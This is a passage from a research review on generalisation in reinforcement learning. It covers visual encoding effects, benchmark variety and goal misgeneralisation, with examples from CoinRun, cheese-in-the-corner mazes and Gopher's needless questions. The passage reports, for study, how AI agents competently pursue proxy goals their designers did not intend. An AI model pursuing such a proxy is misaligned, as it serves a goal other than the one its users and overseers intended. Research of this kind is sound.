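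| Difference | Langosco and colleagues | Brown and Young | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a cell | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | 16 pixels | Partial: agents still preferred the gem to the red line with cells of about 13 pixels |
| Background | Varied textures | Plain, with black walls | Partial: removing textures changed which objects agents chose |
| Colour of the goal | Yellow, which uses two channels | Red or blue, which use one each, or black | Partial: agents trained on a red line split evenly between line and gem |
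| Shapes | Diagonal line and gem | Cross, plus, diamond and ring | Indirect: Brown and Young's shapes differed greatly in strength |
| Network | 15 layers | 3 convolutional layers | None |
| Reward | +10 at the goal | +1 at the goal, −0.1 for other steps | None |

The partial evidence in the table comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who were studying the original maze, not trying to explain a result that appeared later.

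Resolution is an obvious possible explanation. An agent cannot use the shape of an object that is one pixel wide, so colour was often the only cue in the largest of the original mazes. Brown and Young's objects were large enough to have clear shapes, and the first layer of their network processes patches of 8 × 8 pixels, each covering a quarter of a cell. But resolution cannot be the full explanation, because the preference for the gem persisted in the simplified maze, where the shapes were easy to see.

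The colour of the floor may matter more. Brown and Young's floor cannot have been black, because their agents had to find black goals on it. On a white floor, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. A network that learned to find the red cross there would also recognise the blue one, and its behaviour would look like a preference for shape. On a black floor, no channel would show both crosses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work gives this idea some support. When they replaced the textures with grey, every line became visible in all three channels, and the difference between the red-line and green-line results disappeared. Nobody has yet tested whether changing the floor would reverse Brown and Young's result.

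The choice of objects also affects whether shape or colour appears to matter more. Brown and Young's fitted model gives each feature a strength, which measures how much it drives generalisation. The cross has a strength of 8.9, the plus and the ring 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. The diamond is weaker than red or blue, so a study that used only red and blue diamonds would probably have concluded that colour outweighs shape. The four shapes average 6.2 and the three colours 3.6. Without black, the colours average 4.7, so about two fifths of the gap between shapes and colours comes from including black, which was also the colour of the walls.

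Finding out which of these features caused the reversal would require an experiment that changes them one at a time within one maze. Until that is done, neither study supports a general statement about whether reinforcement-learning agents prefer colour or shape.

### Changing the picture and nothing else

The two mazes differ in many ways at once. Other researchers have built environments in which they can change the image without changing the rules, actions or rewards.

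*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the classic puzzle with eight sliding tiles and one gap on a 3 × 3 grid. The tiles carry pieces of a photograph instead of numbers, and the agent has to restore the photograph. Each training run has a fixed pool of photographs, and each episode uses one. A larger pool makes the observations more varied but does not change the puzzle.

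PPO needed 1.75 million steps to reach 80% success with one photograph and 7.8 million with five. With 20 photographs, it solved only 12% of puzzles after 10 million steps. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, worked with 20 photographs but mostly failed with 50. DreamerV3, which also learns to predict how its environment will change, still solved 87% of puzzles with 50 photographs but only 29% with 100.

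De Oliveira and colleagues then tested the agents on new photographs, with five random seeds per configuration. Success rates were close to zero for every method. A PPO agent that solved every puzzle made from its one training photograph solved none made from new ones. Training on more photographs, up to 100, did not help. Agents did better on altered versions of their training photographs, for example with colours inverted or channels shuffled. PPO agents trained on one photograph solved about half of these puzzles.

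This is evidence that learning a task from images need not produce a skill that works with other images. However, the test is harder than a simple change of appearance. An agent trained on one photograph can learn where each piece belongs without learning that neighbouring pieces should match. With a new photograph, it has to work out what the finished picture looks like, which it could avoid doing during training. Numbered tiles would provide that information. New photographs therefore keep the same rules but make the underlying state much harder to infer.

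In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by changing mostly things that a player could ignore. Their environment is a side-scrolling game in which the agent runs and jumps to the right. The agent earns reward for covering new ground and gets small penalties for time, jumping and standing still. They trained PPO agents with a convolutional network on 128 × 128 images, using 10 random seeds for each of 34 comparisons. Each comparison changes one visual setting between training and testing.

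They also prove why any loss of performance must come from the picture. Let O(o|s) be the probability that the game draws image o when the underlying state is s, and let π(a|o) be the agent's policy. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is then

π\*(a|s) = Σ π(a|o) · O(o|s),

where the sum runs over all images. The rest of the game depends only on states and actions, so the image can affect the outcome only through π\*. Changing the picture therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving the picture alone and giving the agent a different policy over states. The proof assumes that the agent reacts only to the current image and has no memory.

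The table shows the average share of runs in which agents got almost to the end of the course.

| What changed | Comparisons | Success before | Success after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
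| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

The effects of individual changes varied even more. Shifting every hue by 180 degrees reduced success by 98.8%, while making the image coarser reduced it by 34.3%. Agents trained on a black background almost always failed when tested against a background of random noise.

Cherepanov and colleagues report that a policy that ignores the image and always runs right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time, although it earns a very poor reward. Agents facing a new filter succeeded only 11% of the time. The altered image therefore led them into actions that were worse than ignoring it, which a loss of useful information alone would not explain. The distance they covered fell by only 11.7%, so measuring movement alone would have missed most of the damage.

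These averages do not measure how fragile agents are in general, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the comparisons after a pilot study with the same type of agent and deliberately included both severe and mild cases. They warn against treating the order of the rows as universal. They also recorded each run's best success rate at any point in training, which is an optimistic measure.

Training on more varied images sometimes removed much of the problem. Switching from a black background to a purple one reduced success by 92.2%, but switching to three new colours reduced it by only 18.8% for agents trained with red, green and blue backgrounds. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds did just as well with a new photograph. In the sliding puzzle, even 100 training photographs were not enough, probably because an agent can learn to ignore a background but must interpret the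 photograph to solve the puzzle.

Randomly changing colours in parts of the training images was a less complete solution, improving results in seven of the eight hardest comparisons but leaving large gaps. Agents trained on cropped or resized images failed to learn the game at all, probably because they need accurate screen positions to time their jumps. Making an agent less sensitive to one part of the encoding can therefore remove information the task requires.

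### When dependence on the encoding is a problem

Defenders of image-based experiments can correctly reply that all learning depends on how the learner receives information. The equation from Cherepanov and colleagues applies just as well if o is a list of numbers or a sentence, and agents can also overfit to observations that contain no image. In the sliding puzzle used by de Oliveira and colleagues, PPO learned faster from the exact positions of the tiles than from one photograph, but soft actor-critic took about 670,000 steps instead of 330,000. They also replaced the convolutional network with a fully connected one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the observation, but it does show that the underlying state is not always the easiest input to learn from.

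Dependence on the encoding is a problem when a conclusion omits a detail it depends on. "Agents prefer colour to shape" leaves out the colour channels, but changing a line from red to green was enough to reverse many agents' choice. The narrower claim that agents trained on yellow lines against these textures usually choose a yellow gem over a red line is still true. The broader claim that an agent can competently pursue an object its designer did not intend also holds, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept finding such agents when they changed the colours, backgrounds and seeds. The changes affected which object an agent pursued and how many agents pursued it.

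The dependence on encoding is worth studying for some purposes. A robot with a camera also receives red, green and blue values, and its designers need to know what happens when the light changes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek give the example of self-driving cars, which have to distinguish red, yellow and green. They add that real images rarely contain colours as pure as those in their maze, so the exact effect may not occur with real images.

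The evidence that image encoding changes which goal a capable agent pursues is also weaker than the evidence that it changes competence. The sliding puzzle and the running game measure whether agents still succeed, and most of the agents' failures there are capability failures. The evidence about goals comes mainly from one family of mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn anything general, and they expect more complex visual agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

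## The case that variety of environments matters more than the type of input

According to the third view, rebuilding the maze with coordinates instead of pixels would repeat the main weakness of the original studies, because the result would still come from one environment with one reward and four moves. Nobody would know whether it held in another environment.

A simple statistical model makes the argument more precise. Suppose a researcher measures some effect, such as the advantage of one training method over another, in E environments with S random seeds in each. The true effect varies between environments with variance V, and the choice of seed adds noise with variance N. If the environments are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, the average result has a variance of

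V/E + N/(E·S).

Adding seeds to an environment reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between seeds. If the variance between environments (V) and the variance between seeds in the same environment (N) are both 1, the average result from 100 seeds in one environment has a variance of 1.01. Using three seeds in each of ten environments lowers that to 0.13, with 30 runs instead of 100.

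The argument has two weak points. If V is small, one environment is enough. And if every environment in the sample gives the agent images, adding more such environments won't show what happens with other inputs.

### Amidar and Procgen

Tiny changes to a single game gave an early sign that V might be large. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward for walking along each line segment of a grid for the first time and has to avoid five enemies. The game always starts the same way, so Witty and colleagues built a version whose starting state they could change. When they filled in one segment in advance, a trained agent earned roughly a tenth of its usual reward, although the board was now closer to completion.

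They also added a segment, removed enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, filled in up to four segments and moved the player's starting position. The last two changes hurt the agent's performance most. It mostly stood still and often failed to complete a single segment. Both of these versions were still playable, since agents trained on them earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward.

Unlike a new background or a shifted hue, these changes affected the underlying state, so a list of coordinates would have changed too. This suggests that the narrow range of situations in training was to blame. In another experiment by Witty and colleagues, agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games, which supports this explanation. But the researchers trained only image-based agents, and they mention an earlier system, Schema Networks,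 that handled similar changes when it had a suitable representation. The type of input could therefore matter as well.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen partly because they thought it hard to draw general conclusions from the few environments that earlier studies had used. Its 16 games include mazes, platform games and space shooters, and one of them is the mouse-and-cheese maze that Langosco and colleagues modified. All 16 games take a 64 × 64 colour image as input and have the same 15 possible actions.

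Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set acts as a curriculum, in which some levels prepare the agent for others. When they trained PPO on one hard level in each of eight games, it scored zero after 200 million steps.

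The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in many Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These experiments mainly show the value of having many levels of the same game. The evidence for having many games comes from comparing algorithms. PPO performed more consistently across Procgen than Rainbow, but Rainbow was much better in several games, so a study of one game could have found either algorithm better.

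Kirk and colleagues list methods that have since raised Procgen scores by altering the training images, changing the training procedure or learning a model of the game. Changes to the network can also help. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) reduced the average gap to the maximum score from 0.58 to 0.36 by giving the agent several consecutive frames, using convolutions that extend over time as well as space, and enlarging the network.

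Recent results still differ greatly from game to game. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports results on a scale where 0 is what an agent can score without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best achievable score. The table gives its results for the three games with the standard 25 million training steps.

| Game | Training levels | New levels | New levels, always taking the likeliest action |
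|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FruitBot | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Heist | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The average score of 0.33 on new levels describes none of the three games well. In StarPilot, the agents did almost as well on new levels as on old ones, while in Heist they did no better than an agent that cannot see. The last column shows the results when the agent always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy. This helps slightly in two games and hurts a lot in Heist.

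Testing on 16 games does not remove the concern about image encoding either. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) varied the image size in all 16 from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels and found that agents generalised better at higher resolutions. The original suite could not have shown this, because every game had the same resolution. The effect of an encoding can also depend on the game. The averaging layer that Trumpp and colleagues added to the standard network helped most in games with a fixed view. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, the unmodified network did better, especially early in training.

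### When the best method depends on the task

If results vary this much, it would help to know which task properties they vary with. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, looked for such properties by testing ways of extracting useful information from images on two collections of tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, agents apply continuous forces to simulated bodies, such as a walking robot. In Atari 100K, agents choose from a short list of actions and have only 100,000 steps to learn each game. Tomar and colleagues also made the control tasks harder by replacing the plain background with irrelevant driving videos.

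Their own method was deliberately simple. An encoder compresses each image into a list of 50 numbers, s. One small network, P, predicts the next list from the current one and the agent's action, a. Another, R, predicts the reward, r, from P's prediction. Alongside the usual reinforcement learning, training minimises

(s′ − P(s, a))² + (r − R(P(s, a)))²,

where s′ is the encoding of the image that actually came next.

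The first term on its own has a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the same 50 numbers, the next list can be predicted with zero error. The second term rules this out, since a constant list cannot predict a changing reward. When Tomar and colleagues removed the reward prediction, the representation collapsed in this way.

This is why reward density matters for the choice of method. If the reward stays at zero for a long time, a constant list predicts it perfectly, so the second term no longer prevents a collapse. One remedy is to make the network reconstruct the whole image from its encoding, but then the encoding has to retain everything in the image, including any video playing in the background. Dreamer, an earlier version of the DreamerV3 used in the sliding-puzzle experiments, learns by reconstruction. It did well against plain backgrounds, but with videos it did worse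 than the simple method on most tasks and failed on some. In a task with sparse reward and a video background, reconstructing only the relevant objects worked well, but the researchers had to tell the network which objects those were.

Tomar and colleagues sorted their tasks into eight categories by collection (which determined whether actions were discrete or continuous), density of reward, presence of distractors and use of image augmentation (random changes to the training images). The methods' relative performance changed so much between categories that they call an average over all eight highly uninformative. They also recommend separating tasks by how far ahead an agent has to plan, which their own categories do not do.

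Their Atari scores are a clear example. DER and DrQ are algorithms designed to learn from little experience, and DrQ uses image augmentation. The table groups the games by an existing classification and counts those in which each algorithm scored higher. Simple exploration is enough to do well in the first two groups, while the last two require harder exploration.

| Type of game | DrQ higher | DER higher |
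|---|---|---|
| Agents can match the best human play | 8 | 2 |
| Agents can exploit the scoring | 3 | 3 |
| Hard exploration, dense reward | 2 | 5 |
| Hard exploration, sparse reward | 0 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 13 | 12 |

DrQ and DER look equally good overall, but DrQ scored higher in eight of the ten games in the first group, and DER scored higher in seven of the nine that are hard to explore. These counts ignore the size of each difference, and the scores are averages of only five runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

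In the second reversal, the effect of augmentation depended on the algorithm. DrQ adds augmentation to an algorithm called OTR, which raised the score in the game Road Runner from 2,697 to 8,895. When Tomar and colleagues added the same augmentation to DER, its score fell from 9,600 to 2,275. Across all 25 games, augmentation improved OTR's score in 16 and reduced DER's in 18. Tomar and colleagues connect the failure to the fact that DER predicts a whole distribution of future rewards. A researcher who tested augmentation with only one of these algorithms would probably have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

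The study is strong evidence against ranking methods by a single average. It is weaker evidence that variety matters more than input type, because all its tasks used images. The categories are also uneven, and the one for sparse rewards in the control suite contains only one task, catching a ball in a cup.

### Tasks outside games and robotics

A collection of many environments can still cover only a few kinds of task. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) list nine main benchmarks for generalisation, all involving video games, robots or simulated navigation. They argue that nobody knows whether progress on such tasks extends to other uses of reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues' list of 55 environments is somewhat more varied, but about half are grids or continuous-control tasks.

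Taboga and colleagues' alternative is to control the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of simulated buildings. They generated 6,000 environments, 1,000 for each of six building types, with different climates, sizes and insulation. The agent observes between 9 and 25 numbers, including the weather, the time and the temperature of each zone. It sets between 2 and 36 continuous controls, such as air flow. At each five-minute step, its reward is

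−(average squared distance from the target temperature) − w·(energy use ÷ typical energy use),

where w sets the importance of saving energy. These tasks therefore differ from a visual maze in their input, their actions and their reward.

First, Taboga and colleagues trained separate PPO agents for eight buildings of each type and compared them with a conventional rule-based controller. The table gives the median results for a constant target temperature with no penalty for energy use. A score below 1 means PPO did better than the controller.

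| Building | One season | Buildings where PPO won | Other season | Buildings where PPO won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.09 | 8 of 8 | 3.23 | 0 of 8 |
| Fast-food restaurant | 0.26 | 6 of 8 | 1.12 | 2 of 8 |
| Small office | 0.95 | 4 of 8 | 0.47 | 8 of 8 |
| Warehouse | 1.03 | 3 of 8 | 2.32 | 0 of 8 |
| Medium office | 2.80 | 0 of 8 | 1.65 | 3 of 8 |
| Shop | 2.42 | 0 of 8 | 2.62 | 0 of 8 |

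PPO beat the controller in every house in one season and in none of them in the other. In the small offices, PPO did better in the season when it did worse in the houses. All of these agents received vectors of numbers as input, so testing on only one vector task could have led to almost any conclusion about PPO. However, part of the variation must come from the controller, because the same rules suit some buildings better than others.

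The effect of the reward also varied with office size. With a high value of w, agents in small offices switched the system off, while temperatures in medium offices hardly changed.

Taboga and colleagues then tested generalisation to 100 new houses. Agents that had trained on many other houses usually kept the temperature near the target, but they did substantially worse than agents trained on the test house itself and failed badly in a few cases. Giving the agents fixed facts about the house, such as its floor area and age, improved the results. In another experiment, they trained one policy on four building types with different numbers of inputs and controls. The policy worked on 20 new buildings of those types and beat the conventional controller in some of them.

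These results show that agents trained without images can also generalise imperfectly. Taboga and colleagues did not test a visual version of the same buildings, so the results do not show whether agents would generalise better or worse with images.

### Variety with control

A defender of testing in a single maze can reply that comparing many environments can show that a result varies, but not why. The Atari games and the control suite, for example, differ in many ways besides whether their actions are discrete. If a method works in one and fails in the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

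Tomar and colleagues ran into this problem with SPR, which predicts future encodings and also uses augmentation. SPR had the best results on Atari, but its prediction technique added almost nothing in the control suite. They could not tell why from the comparison alone, so they removed the augmentation from SPR on Atari. Its advantage over DER largely disappeared, which suggests that prediction alone had contributed little there too.

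They took the same approach to cropping, an augmentation that was very successful in the control suite. The robot is normally in the centre of the picture, so cropping removes the distracting background and leaves the robot intact. When they zoomed the camera out so that cropping left more of the background, the score on two tasks fell from 0.34 to 0.23, which was no better than flipping the image. The measurements were noisy, but the experiment tests a specific explanation, which is about images.

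Kirk and colleagues accept much of the objection. In a purely random generator such as Procgen's, the researcher chooses a seed but has no direct control over what it changes, so the only real choice is how many levels to use for training. They consider such environments unsuitable for studying specific kinds of generalisation and recommend combining random generation with factors the researcher can set.

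Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulation in which friction and gravity can vary. During training, one of them ranges from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 0.2 uses a value outside the training range, which is usually harder. An average over both tests would hide which of them the agent can handle, so Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting results for several test sets separately.

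Existing environments cover some kinds of change much better than others. Of the 55 in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary the observation, but only 19 vary the rules by which the environment changes and 20 vary the reward. None varies only the reward, though an environment that did would be useful for studying goals.

Kirk and colleagues also recommend visually simple environments for research questions that are not about vision. Their examples are the NetHack Learning Environment, based on a dungeon game drawn in text characters, and MiniHack, which lets researchers design their own levels from the same elements. Such environments need less computation, and many practical uses of reinforcement learning, such as recommender systems, involve no images. They warn that agents still have to learn good representations there, because the games contain so many kinds of objects and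 situations. Their advice therefore supports both a wider range of environments and less reliance on images.

Computing time limits how far researchers can combine varied environments with the large numbers of seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found necessary. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a full PPO run on one Procgen game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Training 100 agents on each of the 16 games would take 38,400 hours, compared with about 67 hours for 100 agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze. Cobbe and colleagues used three or four seeds per game. That can be enough to estimate an average across games, but it would almost certainly miss an agent like number 439, the only one of 512 with its particular preference.

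The broad comparisons also measure reward, and none tests which of two goals a capable agent pursues. They show that V is large for algorithms' performance. Nobody has yet measured V across a comparable range of environments for findings about goals, such as the persistence of earlier preferences in Brown and Young's mazes.

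## Do agents learn wrong goals when they do not see pixels?

Researchers have tested which goals agents pursue in a few settings without images. If wrong goals come mainly from the way images encode a maze, agents that receive symbols, numbers or text should rarely learn them. Removing the pixels should make much less difference if the cause is training levels in which two goals earn the same reward.

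### The coin and the cheese

The best-known example of an agent learning a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward and worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dealt with the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

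An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often when it was visible, so seeing it must have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agents' scores.

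Slightly varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position in every level, but only within the last 20% of the level's length. Their agents collected coins wherever they were placed.

Location was a more persistent proxy in the maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around that corner, the agents kept using location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

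The proxies "go right" and "go to the corner" do not involve colour, unlike the preference for a yellow gem, which depended partly on colour channels. An agent given a list of coordinates could therefore learn either proxy. Images could still make these proxies more likely, because an agent has to learn what a coin looks like before it can pursue one, but it can run right without recognising anything. A symbol grid removes most of that difficulty because it has a separate sheet for each kind of object.

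CoinRun also provides some evidence that the image alone does not determine the proxy. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic that estimates future reward, and in these agents the two shared the convolutional layers that process the image. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then altered the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall, although both received the same image through the same layers.

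### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about when training rules out a proxy goal. In both, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training and β is their share in later use. They scale rewards so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1. Since training is never perfect, they assume only that it finds a policy whose performance is within ε of the best possible.

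Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return on a fixed mix of levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy whose average training return is within ε of the best possible but which pursues the proxy perfectly in later use. Its return on the intended goal is then more than βC below the best possible, where C is the loss at which a level counts as distinguishing.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses no return, by definition. In distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1, the whole return, and those levels make up only a share α of training. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

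Theorem 2 concerns training that minimises regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same levels. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the policy the most regret, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the least regret against this adversary. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return in later use, whatever the proxy and the value of β. This holds because a policy that is optimal in every level has no regret, so the minimum is zero, and a policy with regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels has regret of at most ε on every other mix.

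Suppose a mouse gets a return of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, so α = 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there has an average return of 0.99, and the best possible average is 1. If training can end with any policy within ε = 0.02 of the best, it can end with this one. Now suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later. Its average return falls to 0.1, a shortfall of 0.9. With C = 0.95, Theorem 1 guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

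If the cheese is away from the corner in 10% of the training mazes instead, the same mouse averages only 0.9 in training, too far below the best for training to end there. But a mouse that misses the moved cheese a fifth of the time loses only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so training could still produce that mouse. In this example, an acceptable policy can miss the cheese in up to ε/α of the mazes where it has moved. So once α exceeds ε, adding distinguishing levels gradually reduces the possible damage.

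Under regret-based training, the adversary would choose only mazes with moved cheese, where the corner-seeking mouse's regret is 1. An acceptable policy could lose no more than 0.02 on average in those mazes, however rare they were originally.

In both theorems, the policy has direct access to the level and the state, so none of these numbers depends on what the mouse receives as input. An image, a symbol grid and a coordinate list allow exactly the same policies, with the same returns, if each identifies the state.

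The observation does matter if it leaves out information the agent needs, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to cover this. If two mazes look identical but require opposite moves, no policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee then weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the amount by which the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst case exceeds that in later use. A maze image in which the goal has shrunk to nothing, as in some of Langosco and colleagues' tests, would leave out needed information in this way.

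The theorems establish that a wrong goal is possible with any form of input, but they do not predict how often training will produce one. Theorem 1 proves only that an acceptable policy with the wrong goal exists. There are also acceptable policies with the right goal, and which kind an agent learns depends on inductive bias, which the theorems do not model. The input encoding could therefore still have a large effect on how often agents learn the wrong goal.

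### Wrong goals in symbol grids

The best evidence that trained agents learn wrong goals without pixels comes from experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their agents received 15 × 15 grids of symbols. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no reward. In a third environment, Keys and Chests, the proxy goal involves collecting too many keys.

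The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on 256 levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were too rare. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents did not reliably learn the intended goal until α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the agents' failures were not capability failures. At every value of α, the agents in both cheese environments did well when the cheese was in its usual place. As their success with moved cheese fell, they went to the corner or the dish more often.

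Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since more training should reduce ε. But at lower values of α, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Those methods approximate the adversary by storing 4,096 levels in which the agent seems to have high regret. The simpler method, robust prioritised level replay, samples levels from the original mix and replays those with the most regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in each level, which is either the highest return any agent has achieved there during training or the true maximum, calculated with a path-finding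 algorithm.

All the regret-based methods produced the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner with α at 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the calculated maximum was robust in all three environments at every positive value of α, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. But the practical methods do not fully match Theorem 2. With the estimated maximum, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. None of these versions can replay distinguishing levels if the original mix has none, but a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese succeeded even when α was zero.

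Selecting mazes by regret rather than by low return was also important. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the mazes generated with cheese in the corner. No policy can reach it, so these mazes have no regret and a regret-based adversary soon discards them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that selected mazes with low returns instead, impossible mazes filled about 80% of its store at most values of α. The agents trained with it failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

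These experiments rule out some explanations that depend on images. The grids contain no colours or textures, and each object fills one cell, so objects cannot shrink until they disappear, as they could in the 64 × 64 images. But the grids keep the spatial layout of a picture, and a convolutional network processes them, so an agent that learns to go to a corner might be relying on that layout. The results therefore show that agents can learn wrong goals without colour, but not how much this depends on spatial layout.

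### A policy simple enough to read

A smaller study removes the convolutional network as well. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which uses PPO to train a decision tree instead of a neural network policy. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, so a person can read the learned rule directly.

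They applied it to DistShift, a gridworld in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. In training, the lava never moved and the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent could turn or move forward, and its input was a symbolic view of 3 × 3 cells. Each question in the tree is whether a given cell of that view contains a certain kind of object, such as whether there is lava directly ahead.

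The tree solved the training level with an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary fully connected network. But its decision rules amounted to following the wall and not stepping into lava. Marton and colleagues could see from this that it had not learned the intended task. They then tested it with the goal and the lava in new places. In both of their illustrated examples it got stuck at the lava, in one after following the wall and in the other after passing right beside the goal. They report that policies without trees behaved the same way but give no figures.

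After retraining on levels with random positions, the tree solved the new levels. The new tree contained explicit checks for the goal, for example in the cells to the left, to the right and directly ahead.

Marton and colleagues call the original behaviour goal misgeneralisation, as does Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which presents the same case. That description is only partly convincing. Walking past the goal resembles running past the coin in CoinRun, but getting stuck at lava is a loss of competence. The tree also bases each move on the few cells around the agent, so Langosco and colleagues' measure might well classify its behaviour as a mechanical rule instead of the pursuit of a goal. DistShift is good evidence that a policy that uses neither pixels nor convolution can succeed for the wrong reason, but weaker evidence that it can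 competently pursue a wrong goal.

### Text, three numbers and scripted paths

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in text. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example conversations in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. They also told Gopher in the instructions that the computer asks for unknown values and answers when it knows them all.

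The model then usually handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. With no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, for example, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied. Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. They tested the model on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

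The ten examples fit both "ask for what you do not know" and "always ask something first", much as the training mazes fit both "cheese" and "corner". The experiment used neither images nor reinforcement learning. Gopher picked up the pattern from the prompt alone, without any reward or change to its weights. The result is therefore a useful analogy for reinforcement-learning agents, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are to learn wrong goals from text.

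Shah and colleagues give a simpler made-up example with three weights and no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. The customer dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, as if the customer liked expensive flights and night travel. The table shows one of the customer's two past choices.

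| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with the true weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

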